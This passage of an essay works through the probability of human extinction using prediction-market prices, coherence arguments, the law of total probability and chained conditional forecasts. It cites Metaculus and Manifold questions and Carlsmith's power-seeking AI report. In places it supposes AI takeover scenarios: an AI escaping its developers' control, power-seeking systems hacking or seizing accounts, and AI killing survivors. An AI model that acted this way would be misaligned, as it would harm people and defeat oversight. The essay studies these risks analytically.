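| None | $1 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| One | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Two | $1 | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Three | $1 | $3 | $3 | $1 |

E can happen only if all three precursors do, and in that case the portfolio pays a dollar. It never leaves the trader owing money, so it is a hedge, and the cap on P(E) is 10%. Looking only for the lowest price on the list would miss this cap. The method helps only when the single contracts have high prices. If they cost 30 cents each, the portfolio would always cost more than one joint contract.

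Financial firms use the same reasoning to price contracts that rarely trade. Economists developed the relevant result, the *fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, in the 1970s. Roughly, a market offers no riskless profit if and only if some set of probabilities makes every contract's price equal to its average future payment, adjusted for interest. Maggis quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who wrote that this is de Finetti's theorem "with discounting thrown in" and that de Finetti arrived at it 40 years earlier.

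Finance applies a slightly stricter standard, as Maggis also shows. It rules out any free portfolio that cannot lose and might win, whereas coherence rules out only those that win in every outcome. If E cost exactly 20 cents, a trader could sell it and buy the joint contract at no net cost, and she would win a dollar if M₁ and M₂ happened without E. If E cost nothing, she could take it and might win a dollar. Under the stricter standard, P(E) must therefore be above zero and below 20%, though one in a trillion would still be allowed.

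### Many questions at once

Each extra question doubles the number of atoms. Three questions give 8 atoms, 20 give about a million and 40 give more than a trillion, so a program that lists them all soon becomes too large to run. Logical relations between the questions sometimes reduce the number. Manifold's ladder of AI disasters has eight rungs, which would otherwise give 256 combinations of answers, but only nine are possible because a disaster that reaches one rung also reaches every rung below it.

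A fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the best range for the probability that at least one of several events happens is *NP-hard*. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A fast way to find the lower end of the range would also solve a problem about colouring the points of a network, and a fast way to find the upper end would show whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to each other.

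The problem is hard even if the only prices are on single events and pairs. Earlier researchers had proved that checking whether such prices are consistent is NP-hard. Kaski and colleagues showed that finding the range remains hard when the prices are known to be consistent. Computing a cap on P(E) from many necessary precursors is also hard, because the probability that they all happen is one minus the probability that at least one fails.

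The tightest bounds are easy to find in two cases. If only single events have prices, the Boole–Fréchet inequalities give the bounds. If every possible joint event has a price, adding and subtracting those prices gives the exact probability that at least one event happens. Real collections of contracts usually fall between these cases, where the tightest bounds are harder to find. Even then, any hedge a trader finds gives a valid upper bound on P(E), though it may be loose.

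The method also accepts information other than exact prices. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman, 1990) extends it to upper and lower limits on probabilities, judgements that one event is more likely than another, and limits on conditional probabilities. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2013) proves a version for quantities with no upper limit, which may include financial losses.

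*Probability bounds of logical expressions* introduces free software for such calculations and applies it to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant the remaining door. The usual answer, that switching wins with probability 2/3, assumes that the host chooses at random when both other doors hide goats. Without that assumption, the software gives a range from 1/2 to 1.

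Another of its examples is a hypothesis with a probability of 70% given one piece of evidence and 80% given another. Its probability given both can be anything from 0% to 100%, because the two pieces of evidence may rarely occur together, and the hypothesis may be much more or less likely when they do. Forecasts of extinction given each of two precursors that are merely correlated with it therefore put no limit on the probability of extinction given both. If both precursors are necessary for extinction, its probability given both must be at least as high as the higher of the two forecasts, but can still be as high as 100%.

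### Bets that nobody can settle

The trade against a price of 25 cents for E has the same problem as any other bet on extinction. If E happens, nobody will collect the dollar the trader owes, so she can sell E at any price above zero and profit without buying a hedge. Someone who privately believes that E has a 25% chance and the joint event a 20% chance will also never lose money through that contradiction. Why, then, should she care whether her beliefs are coherent?

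De Finetti's own philosophy partly supports this objection. Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti regarded probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty and assigned them only to events that people can verify. A bet on an unverifiable event is never settled, so nobody loses it, whether or not the prices are coherent.

Replacing bets with scores leads to the same result. De Finetti later preferred a version of the *Brier score*, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). As Berkovitz reconstructs the rule, the penalty applies only to verifiable events, so a forecast of an unverifiable event receives no penalty, whatever its value. Bets on mathematical conjectures raise a similar problem. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out that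 the usual argument assumes every bet is eventually decided, but nobody may ever prove or disprove a given conjecture.

E may be verifiable in de Finetti's sense. People alive in 2100 could confirm that E has not happened. If E does happen, the number of survivors is still a definite fact, even if nobody can count them. De Finetti called the notion of verifiability "often vague and illusive", and on Berkovitz's reading he accepted highly idealised forms of it.

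Other philosophers deny that coherence has much to do with losing money. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, follows Frank Ramsey, another founder of subjective probability, in treating the Dutch book as a dramatic illustration of a flaw that exists whether or not anyone loses money. He writes that objecting that the bets may never pay off would "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He calls the flaw "divided-mind inconsistency", which means valuing the same thing in two different ways at once.

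The person with the contradictory beliefs about E has this flaw. The joint event happens in two cases, when E happens and when M₁ and M₂ happen without E. She gives it a 20% chance when she thinks of it as one event, but she must give it at least 25% when she thinks of it as two cases, because E alone accounts for that much. This is a mistake even if no one can ever settle a bet on the event. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, also models incoherence on logical inconsistency. On her account, people are incoherent if the bets they would accept as fair include a set that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

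Armendt acknowledges a serious difficulty with the argument, which assumes that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. This assumption can fail. In Berkovitz's example, a bus ticket costs two dollars, so two bets that pay a dollar each may be nearly worthless separately but valuable together. Extinction is a far more extreme case, because a dollar is worth nothing when the contract on E pays.

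This reply therefore can't show that anyone should pay a particular price for a contract on E. It applies to the probabilities people use to reason and plan. A government would be treating extinction as more likely than a group of disasters that includes it if it used 25% to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction and 20% to prepare for all disasters that meet M₁ and M₂. This inconsistency would distort its spending long before any bet was settled.

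A different reply appeals to accuracy. The philosopher James M. Joyce argued in 1998 and 2009 that for every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth however things turn out. We can use the Brier score to test this on the same example. Suppose one forecaster gives the joint event 20% and E 25%, while another gives both 22.5%. The table shows their total penalties, where lower is better.

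| Outcome | 20% and 25% | 22.5% and 22.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The joint event does not happen | 0.10250 | 0.10125 |
| The joint event happens without E | 0.70250 | 0.65125 |
| E happens | 1.20250 | 1.20125 |

The coherent forecaster does better in every row. Her forecasts are closer to what happened even in the last row, where nobody is left to calculate the scores.

There is good reason to keep the third row, even though no one would be alive to score the forecasts in that outcome. In the first two rows, a forecast of 0% for E beats every other forecast, including 1%. If we counted only those rows, we would have to reject every estimate of extinction risk above zero, coherent or not, just because no one would survive to check it.

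Berkovitz criticises Joyce's argument on other grounds. If closeness to the truth is the aim, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, and it is hard to explain why anyone should hold a belief in between. Suppose a biased coin with a 30% chance of landing heads lands heads. A forecast of 90% was closer to the truth than 30%, although 30% was the better judgement. This is a fair criticism of using accuracy to explain which probability to choose. It doesn't apply to the comparison in the table, because 22.5% for both events is closer to the truth in every outcome, so nobody has to know which outcome will occur. The comparison does depend on an acceptable measure of distance, and Joyce had to defend his choice of measures at length.

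As the objection shows, hedging is not what would keep the price of E below 20 cents, because traders would sell E without a hedge at any price above zero. But a person who accepts a 20% chance of the joint event still can't believe that E is likelier than that, and the simplest reason is that the two beliefs would be inconsistent.

### Why the floor stays at zero

In the population example, the joint contract lowered the upper bound from 30% to 20% but left the lower bound at zero. No further contracts of this kind could have raised the lower bound. The lowest coherent value of P(E) is 0 whenever the prices are coherent, the contracts' payments depend only on which precursors happen, and humanity could avoid E under every combination of precursor outcomes. This holds for any number of precursors and contracts, including joint contracts.

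To prove this, we first assign probabilities to the combinations of answers to the precursor questions so that they match all the prices. We can do this because the prices are coherent. By assumption, every combination contains an atom in which E doesn't happen, and it may also contain one in which E does. We give the combination's whole probability to the atom without E. The prices still match, because every contract pays the same in both atoms, and P(E) is 0. No probability can be lower than 0, so the bound is exact.

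The hedging argument leads to the same conclusion. A lower bound above zero would require a portfolio that has a positive price and never pays more than the contract on E. That contract pays nothing when E does not happen, so the portfolio's payoff must then be zero or negative. But the payoff depends only on the precursors, and every combination of precursors can occur without E. The payoff is therefore never positive, and a positive price for the portfolio would be incoherent.

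A zero probability of extinction would be coherent with the prices even if contracts on the arrival of AGI, on an AI escaping its developers' control and on an AI disaster that kills a billion people all cost 99 cents. It would also be coherent with a complete set of joint prices on every combination of the three events.

The cap differs from the floor because some combinations rule E out. If every combination has a price, the cap is the total probability of the combinations in which E could happen. In the population example, E could happen only if both M₁ and M₂ do, which has a probability of 20%. E also requires the population to fall by more than 60% within five years, so if a contract that pays only when all three happen were priced at 8 cents, the cap would fall to 8%. Contracts that add more necessary conditions could lower the cap further, but they would not change the floor.

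In the earlier case, prices of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gave a floor of 40% only because we assumed that the three events together guarantee extinction. That assumption deletes the atom in which all three happen and humanity survives. If we put that atom back, the floor drops to zero, even if everyone agrees that survival would be extremely unlikely, because the linear program can use that judgment only if someone puts a number on it. A forecaster who believes that the three events together would make extinction 99% certain gets a floor of 0.99 × 0.4, or 39.6%. That floor depends on the 99%, a conditional probability that none of the contracts can provide.

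## The law of total probability and the links that no market prices

The 99% in that example is a conditional link. A forecaster who wants a single number for P(E) needs two such links for each precursor, namely the probability of extinction if the precursor happens and the probability if it doesn't. The *law of total probability* combines them with the precursor's price. If m is the price of M, x is P(E | M) and y is P(E | not M), then:

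P(E) = m·x + (1 − m)·y

The formula splits E into two cases. Either E happens together with M, which has probability m·x by the definition of conditional probability, or E happens without M, which has probability (1 − m)·y. These cases don't overlap, and together they cover every way E can happen, so their probabilities add up to P(E).

P(E) is therefore a weighted average of x and y, so it always lies between them. The price gives us only the weights. For example, let M be the public announcement of a general AI system by June 2041. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave M a 75% chance. If we know only that m is 0.75, P(E) could be anything from 0 (if x and y are both 0) to 1 (if both are 1).

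Knowing one of the two links narrows the range for P(E), but often not by much. If we know only that x is 10%, the case with M contributes 7.5 percentage points and the case without M contributes anything from 0 to 25, so P(E) is between 7.5% and 32.5%. If we know only that y is 1%, P(E) is between 0.25% and 75.25%. The width of the range equals the probability of the case whose link is unknown.

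People sometimes multiply m by x and treat the product as P(E). This assumes that y is zero, so that E cannot happen without M. If E can happen without M, the product is only a lower bound on P(E).

### Which number matters most

The formula also shows how far an error in each number carries through to the answer. If the other two numbers stay fixed:

- raising x by one percentage point raises P(E) by m points
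- raising y by one point raises P(E) by 1 − m points
- raising m by one point raises P(E) by x − y points

A market can help only with the third effect, which depends on x − y, the difference between the links. If M doesn't change the chance of extinction, x equals y and even a perfect price doesn't help us estimate P(E). If M makes extinction less likely, x − y is negative and a higher price implies a lower P(E).

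| What changes | What stays fixed | P(E) before | P(E) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 1% to 50% | m = 75%, y = 1% | 1% | 38% |
| y from 1% to 10% | m = 75%, x = 10% | 7.75% | 10% |
| m from 60% to 90% | x = 10%, y = 1% | 6.4% | 9.1% |

The first row covers a wider range than the others, but the difference remains if we compare equal changes. Near x = 10% and m = 75%, a one-point error in x changes P(E) by 0.75 points, while a one-point error in the price changes it by 0.09 points. If the market price of AGI arriving by some date rose from 60% to 90%, this forecaster's estimate would rise by less than three points.

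The price matters more to a pessimist. Someone who thinks x is 90% and y is 1% has an estimate of 54% when m is 60% and 81% when m is 90%. Each one-point rise in the price raises her estimate of P(E) by 0.89 points, which is more than a one-point rise in x would add whenever m is below 89%. Two people who disagree about x can therefore revise m by the same amount after reading the same news about AGI, yet change their estimates of P(E) by very different amounts, without either making a mistake.

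### What a direct forecast allows

The law can also be used in reverse. A forecaster who already has a figure for P(E) can find out how alarming a precursor is allowed to be. E and M together can't be more likely than E alone, so m·x is at most P(E). Dividing by m gives:

P(E | M) ≤ P(E) / m

If P(E) is 2%, reaching a milestone priced at 75 cents can raise it to at most 2.7%, while reaching one priced at 5 cents can raise it to at most 40%.

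| Price of M | Highest P(E given M) if P(E) is 2% | Highest P(E given M) if P(E) is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | no limit |
| 10% | 20% | no limit |
| 25% | 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 10.5% |

An event that everyone expects can't raise P(E) much when it happens, because the forecast of extinction already takes it into account. Its absence can raise P(E) much more. By the same argument, if the event priced at 75% doesn't happen, P(E) can rise from 2% to as much as 8%. But P(E) is a weighted average of x and y, so if one outcome raises it, the other must lower it.

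P(E | M) reaches the limit exactly when y is zero, as it is when M is a necessary precursor of E. A 10% fall in population is necessary for E, and Metaculus forecasts of 35% for the fall and 2% for E together imply that such a fall would turn into E about 6% of the time. This 6% is a conditional link, but it is calculated from the direct forecast of E, so multiplying it by 35% returns the original 2% and gives no evidence that the 2% was right.

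### Splitting the future by when AGI arrives

The law works for any number of cases, as long as exactly one of them must happen. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) used it to ask how the risk from AI depends on when AGI arrives. His forecasts were for existential catastrophe, a term that usually covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk if it does | Contribution |
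|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

He started with an overall risk of about 50%, rather than deriving it from the calculation, and divided the other 50% among three ways of succeeding: 10% for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turning out to be fairly easy, 20% for solving it mostly through hard technical work, and 20% for technical work strongly aided by governance that slows development down. He thought extra time would help most with the second, since researchers would have longer to work and the field would have longer to grow. He was unsure whether delay would help with the third at all, because the leading developers might by then be less willing to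 coordinate. He translated these intuitions "very roughly" into the numbers in the table and then checked that they added up to his original estimate.

His five risks are close together, so his total had to fall between 45% and 65%, whenever he expected AGI to arrive. Replacing his dates with newer ones shows how little they matter. He had given only a 9% chance of AGI before 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance before late March 2028, 50% before November 2030 and 75% before October 2036. With these dates and his old risks, the total is between about 54% and 58%.

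Within a month of his post, the same question appeared on Metaculus as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). Its users' forecasts vary much more with the date AGI arrives. The forecast risk is 50% if AGI arrives from 2025 to 2029, 28% from 2030 to 2039, 16% from 2040 to 2059 and 15% from 2060 to 2099.

To get a total from these, we need the probability of each period. The site's forecast of AGI's arrival shows only three dates, which divide the future into four parts with a 25% chance each. In June 2026 they were March 2029, February 2033 and June 2041. The second part straddles the start of 2030, so the risk in it is between 28% and 50%, depending on how much of its probability falls before that date. The third part straddles 2040 in the same way. The fourth includes the possibility that AGI comes after 2099 or never, for which the question gives no risk.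 We assume that risk is between 0 and 16%.

| AGI announced | Chance | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2029 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| March 2029 to February 2033 | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| February 2033 to June 2041 | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| After June 2041, or never | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| **Total risk** | | **23.5%** | **36%** |

The July dates raise the range to 26.5–39%. Each end rose by only three points, although the median had moved more than two years closer. Even this small rise assumes that the risks for each period stayed the same, but the old risks no longer apply if AGI is arriving sooner because researchers have found an easier and safer way to build it.

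The price and the link also have to refer to the same event. One reply to elifland asked which definition of AGI he was using, and the answer can matter more than the dates. Metaculus has a second question on "weakly general" AI, with a lower bar. In July 2026 its three dates were September 2026, September 2027 and November 2029, all before 2030. If we wrongly combined these with the risks above, taking m from one definition and x from another, the total would be between 37.5% and 50%, even though nobody had changed their mind about AI.

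### Why the direct forecast is so much lower

The total from the arrival dates is at least eleven times the 2% that Metaculus users gave E, and most of that gap doesn't depend on uncertain dates. The first row of the table alone contributes 12.5%. By the reverse bound, anyone who gives E a 2% chance and AGI a 25% chance of arriving before March 2029 can give E at most an 8% chance if AGI arrives by then, whereas the forecast on the arrival question is 50%.

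*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, describes an earlier version of this conflict. Risks on the arrival question then ranged from 9.3% to 50%, while Metaculus gave 0.3% to human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The post called these estimates "definitely not consistent". That would be right if both questions were about extinction, but the arrival question may not be.

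The arrival question's title refers to existential risk. If an AI took permanent control of the world and left eight billion people alive, most people who use the term would call that an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as E. The arrival question also stays open until 2125, while E has to happen before 2100.

If every instance of E is also an existential catastrophe, the difference in definition can reconcile the two views only if at most 2 / 23.5 of these catastrophes, or about 9%, would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. At the top of the range, the figure is below 6%. Someone who holds both views must therefore expect AI to end in existential catastrophe about a quarter of the time or more, and expect more than nine in ten of those catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 survivors.

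Another Metaculus forecast gives that view some support. On a question listed beside lbiii's, 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction within 20 years at 22% if the population fell below 400 million by 2100. If every catastrophe in the arrival question brought the population that low, and the 22% applied to each, the total would shrink to between 5% and 8%, still more than twice the direct forecast. Allowing for catastrophes that leave billions alive would lower it further, perhaps to 2%. But the 22% covers population falls from all causes, including nuclear wars and pandemics, and an AI that had already killed 95% of humanity might well go on to kill the rest.

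A question specifically about extinction gives a figure much closer to the direct forecast. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 2% in October 2025 and 1% in July 2026. The five-year limit excludes slower disasters, so these forecasts don't contradict the 50% outright. But they suggest that the word "extinct" either greatly lowers people's answers or attracts different people.

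The crowds probably do differ, and a single headline number doesn't show how much people within each crowd disagree. When lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, the median forecast of E was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%. Half the forecasts were at 1% or below, so the other half must have averaged at least 37%. If the site had displayed the mean, the direct forecast would have been close to the bottom of the range from the arrival dates.

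There is a mathematical problem with medians too. The law of total probability applies to one person's beliefs, and medians don't have to obey it even when every forecaster does. Suppose three people agree that AGI is equally likely to come early or late:

| Forecaster | Risk if early | Risk if late | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Second | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 50% |
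| **Median** | **50%** | **50%** | **25%** |

Combining the two median risks gives a total of 50%, although the median of the three totals is 25% and every forecaster is consistent. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap on Metaculus, because it requires different people to fear early AGI and late AGI, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous usually thinks so for every date. If the forecasters rank in the same order on every risk and agree on the dates, combining the median risks gives the median total.

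Poor incentives are a fairly weak explanation for the gap. The forum post cites a commenter called Linch, who warned that some forecasters joke about giving low answers to existential questions because nobody will score them if everyone dies. That would lower both the direct forecast and the conditional ones, so it could explain the gap only if it affected one much more than the other. Linch also said that one of his own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%. If so, forecasters do not hold their estimates of these links very firmly.

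The arrival-date total depends almost entirely on four conditional risks, which are as much matters of opinion as the direct forecast of 2%, so it does not correct that forecast. But someone who accepts both sets of numbers cannot consistently think that existential catastrophe from AI would usually mean extinction.

### A test on Manifold's conditional market

In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, the market on E mentioned earlier, only the condition changes from one price to the next. The conditions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of informative questions, and three of them appear both as happening and as not happening. Each of these three pairs supplies an x and a y, which combine with the price of the condition to give a complete estimate of P(E). All three estimates should be equal, and differences in definition can't explain any gap between them.

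Manifold lists the prices of the conditions on separate pages. The question on power-seeking AI, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, stood at 66% in May 2025. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34% in December 2025, and *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* stood at 25% in April 2025.

| Condition M | m | x | y | Implied P(E) |
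|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 | 66% | 45% | 13% | 34% |
| AI causes administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 13% | 5% | 7% |

The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest. Manifold's much busier direct market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026, between the second and third estimates.

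The conditional prices are from May 2026, so the prices of the conditions are between five and thirteen months older. Newer prices for the conditions would change the estimates but could not plausibly make them agree. P(E) has to lie between x and y, whatever m is, so the shutdown pair implies that P(E) is at least 13%, and the revenue pair implies that it is at most 13%. Apart from rounding, both can be right only if P(E) is exactly 13%. Traders would then have to be certain that no developer will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and that revenue will keep doubling.

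The revenue pair also shows that a disputed price can have little effect on the implied P(E). Metaculus's forecast on the same question, *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), was 40% in August 2025, after moving 21 points in a week. Using 40% instead of Manifold's 25% raises the implied P(E) only from 7% to just over 8%, because x and y are only eight points apart.

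Some of the contradiction may come from traders who went by the question's title instead of its rules. "Administrative disempowerment" sounds like an AI taking over a government, and a commenter on the question complained that most people would read it that way. But the rules only require AI systems to keep 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their savings for a year, or 3% of its residents from travelling for three months. A bank's faulty fraud detector could do the first. A trader who read only the title might give E a 34% chance after such an event, while one who had read the rules might barely change her estimate. The 34% price of the condition has the same problem, and the people who set the two prices may not have had the same event in mind.

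In the shutdown pair, E has a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't. A shutdown is evidence that power-seeking systems exist, because the condition requires that a system costing at least $5 million has first done something like hacking, taking over a bank account or interfering with weapons. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that shutting one down is dangerous. If a government banned such shutdowns, m would fall and the formula with the old x and y would give a lower risk of extinction, though the true risk would probably rise. Conditional links describe what we should believe after learning that something happened, and can't by themselves predict the effect of making it happen.

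The market's last two prices, 66% with an insufficient response and 4% without one, are both conditional on an AI catastrophe before 2050. They don't form a fourth pair, because neither covers a world without such a catastrophe, in which E could still happen in the fifty years after 2050. The prices put P(E) between 4% and 66% given a catastrophe, but don't constrain it without one.

The conditional market has only two traders, so it is weak evidence about what anyone believes. More trading might fix this. A correct bet on extinction pays nobody, but a trader can profit from the contradiction in the prices without taking any view on extinction. Suppose all the prices in the table were available at once, each winning bet paid a dollar, and the site returned the stake whenever a bet's condition failed.

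She first buys E given that revenue doubles, for 13 cents, and E given that it doesn't, for 5 cents. One of these bets will be cancelled, refunding her 5 cents if revenue doubles and 13 cents if it doesn't. She can collect the refund's market value in advance, which is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 13 = 11 cents, by selling contracts on revenue that pay out the same amounts. This leaves her with a claim that costs her 7 cents and pays a dollar if E happens. She then does the reverse with the shutdown bets, which amounts to selling the same claim for 34 cents.

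If E happens, the dollar she is owed cancels the dollar she owes, and if it doesn't, neither claim pays. She keeps 27 cents either way and can spend it in any future where there are people to spend money. In practice, these markets are so thinly traded that her own trades would move the prices after a small stake, and some of her mana could be stuck until 2100.

Enough trading of this kind would make the three pairs imply the same value of P(E), but it would not push that value towards the truth. The trader profits only from differences between the pairs, so she would stop once they all implied the same value, whether that was 1% or 40%.

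## Chains of conditional judgements

Each conditional link so far has gone from a precursor to extinction in one step. A forecaster who finds that step hard to judge can divide it into smaller ones. She might estimate how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, how likely that catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone, and how likely the survivors are to die out. Multiplying these estimates, using the *chain rule*, gives a single probability.

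### The chain rule

For two events, the rule is the definition of conditional probability rearranged: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Each further event adds a factor, which is its probability given everything earlier in the chain:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

This holds for any events, in any order, however they depend on each other. Multiplying marginal prices is correct only if the events are independent. In the earlier example, contracts on two kinds of population decline cost 60 and 30 cents, and the joint contract cost 20 cents. These prices imply a one-third chance of the second event given the first. Multiplying 60% by 1/3 gives the correct 20%, while multiplying 60% by 30% gives 18%.

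The error is much larger for Manifold's markets on AI disasters, where reaching each death toll requires passing all the smaller ones. In April 2025, the prices were 18% for at least 10 million deaths, 16% for 100 million and 7% for a billion. These prices imply that if the death toll reaches 10 million, it has an 89% chance (16/18) of reaching 100 million, and if it reaches 100 million, it has a 44% chance (7/16) of reaching a billion. Multiplying 18% × 89% × 44% gives 7%, which matches the price for a billion deaths. Multiplying the three prices instead gives 0.2%, which is 35 times too low.

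If every event in a chain is necessary for E, the product of the conditional probabilities up to any point is an upper bound on P(E), and each further step lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged. To estimate P(E), we also need the probability of E given that every event in the chain has occurred.

### The Ragnarök questions

Tamay's question about a 10% fall in population, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, can start such a chain, because E cannot happen without a fall of that size. A second question in the series is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". A third, opened in 2019, is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%.

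The last step comes from outside the series. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) covers the case where fewer than 400 million people remain, about 5% of today's population.

| Step | Forecast | Date | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 35% | October 2025 | 35% |
| The catastrophe is due to AI | 25% | June 2026 | 8.8% |
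| It reduces the population by at least 95% | 30% | November 2025 | 2.6% |
| The survivors die out within 20 years | 22% | October 2025 | 0.6% |

If the questions fit together exactly, the second and third steps lower the cap on P(E) from 35% to 8.8% and then to 2.6%. They do fit together on population size. The series counts a 95% fall if it happens within 25 years, and there are three such periods between 2025 and 2100. If more than 5% of the population remained after each one, the population in 2100 would be more than 8.2 billion × 0.05³, or about a million. E therefore requires a 95% fall within at least one of these periods.

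The causes fit less well. The series counts a catastrophe as an AI failure if it results "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. An engineered pandemic that nobody could have started without AI can count as E, but forecasters might class it as a biological catastrophe, and the caps of 8.8% and 2.6% leave out any cases classed that way.

We can avoid this problem by ignoring causes. Metaculus also forecasts a 10% chance that a global catastrophe of any kind, if one occurs, will reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying this by 35%, the cap from the 10% fall alone, gives a cap of 3.5% that applies to E whatever role AI plays.

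Both chains still assume that each question is about the same catastrophe. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity in 2040 and an AI killed the rest in 2080, a forecaster thinking only of the pandemic would miss E. The caps also come from different groups of forecasters at different times. Only someone who accepts all the forecasts in a chain has to accept its cap.

### From collapse to extinction

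The 22% for the last step is for all causes combined. Using it for AI gives the 0.6% in the table, but lbiii's direct question on E had a 2% forecast. To get 2% from the same chain, the last step would have to be 2 / 2.6, or about 76%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a displayed 2% could be as low as 1.5%, and even that would require 57%.

The figure for AI may well be higher than for other causes, because an AI could go on to kill the survivors. A pandemic, by contrast, spreads less easily as the population thins, and a nuclear war ends when the missiles run out.

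But this difference can't justify 76% if the other forecasts are right. In those forecasts, 10% of global catastrophes reduce the population by 95%, and 7.5% (25% × 30%) are AI catastrophes that do so, which means AI causes three-quarters of such collapses. If 76% of the AI collapses ended in extinction, 57% of all collapses would, even if humanity survived every other kind. If the overall figure is 22%, the figure for AI can be at most 29%.

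E does not quite require extinction, so the forecasts could be consistent if a few thousand people often survived. But if AI reduced the population below 5,000 after 76% of the collapses it caused, and caused extinction after at most 29%, people would have to survive for at least 20 years in more than 60% of the cases of E. That survival rate is hard to believe if an AI had just hunted down all but a few thousand people, but easier to believe if a pandemic had missed some remote islands.

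The chain for all causes, 35% × 10% × 22%, gives about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Metaculus users gave human extinction from any cause before 2100. The forecasts that mention extinction therefore agree fairly well, and the 2% for E is the outlier. Forecasters may have had different scenarios in mind when they read "below 5000", or the 76 people who answered that question may have been more worried about AI.

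Whoever is right, the last step determines where P(E) falls between zero and the cap, and it has the weakest support. The forecast for it has been 21%, 22% and 29% at different times, with 41 to 44 forecasters. When it was 21%, the middle half of their answers ran from 8% to 40%. A market could in principle price the first three steps, because hundreds of millions of people might survive a 95% fall in population and could collect on their contracts, but nobody could collect on a contract for the last step.

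### How the forecasts moved

The cap of 2.6% would have been much higher a year or two earlier.

| Date | 10% fall | Due to AI | 95% fall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

The probability of a 10% fall rose slightly while the cap fell by almost two-thirds. Anyone who followed only the first forecast would have concluded that the risk was stable or rising. Most of the change came from the third link, which was 68% in Tamay's series around October 2024 and as low as 22% in August 2025. Combining that 22% with the 27% that forecasters gave the second link in October would have put the cap at 2.1%. A direct forecast of 2% would then have meant that almost every AI collapse led to E.

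This decline is weak evidence that AI became safer. The 95% question had 226 forecasters when the forecast was 68% and 309 when it was 30%, so some of the drop may reflect a change in who was answering. The average answer in October 2024 was also 60%, lower than the median.

Forecasters disagree widely about every step. In early 2025, the middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 52% for the 10% fall, from 15% to 75% for AI as the cause (380 Metaculus forecasters in January) and from 15% to 87.5% for the 95% fall. Multiplying the lower quartiles gives 0.3%, and multiplying the upper quartiles gives 34%.

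Multiplying the three lower quartiles gives 0.3% and multiplying the three upper quartiles gives 34%, but the middle half of forecasters' own products may not span that range. A quarter of forecasters are at or below the lower quartile on each question, but they may be different people each time. If their answers to the three questions were unrelated, only one forecaster in 64 would be in the bottom quarter on all three. The two products would be the true quartiles if the same people answered every question and ranked in the same order on each. Someone who fears AI probably gives high answers to all three, so the true range may still be very wide.

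### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. Carlsmith estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 because they seek power in ways nobody intended.

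| Step, by 2070 | Chance given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
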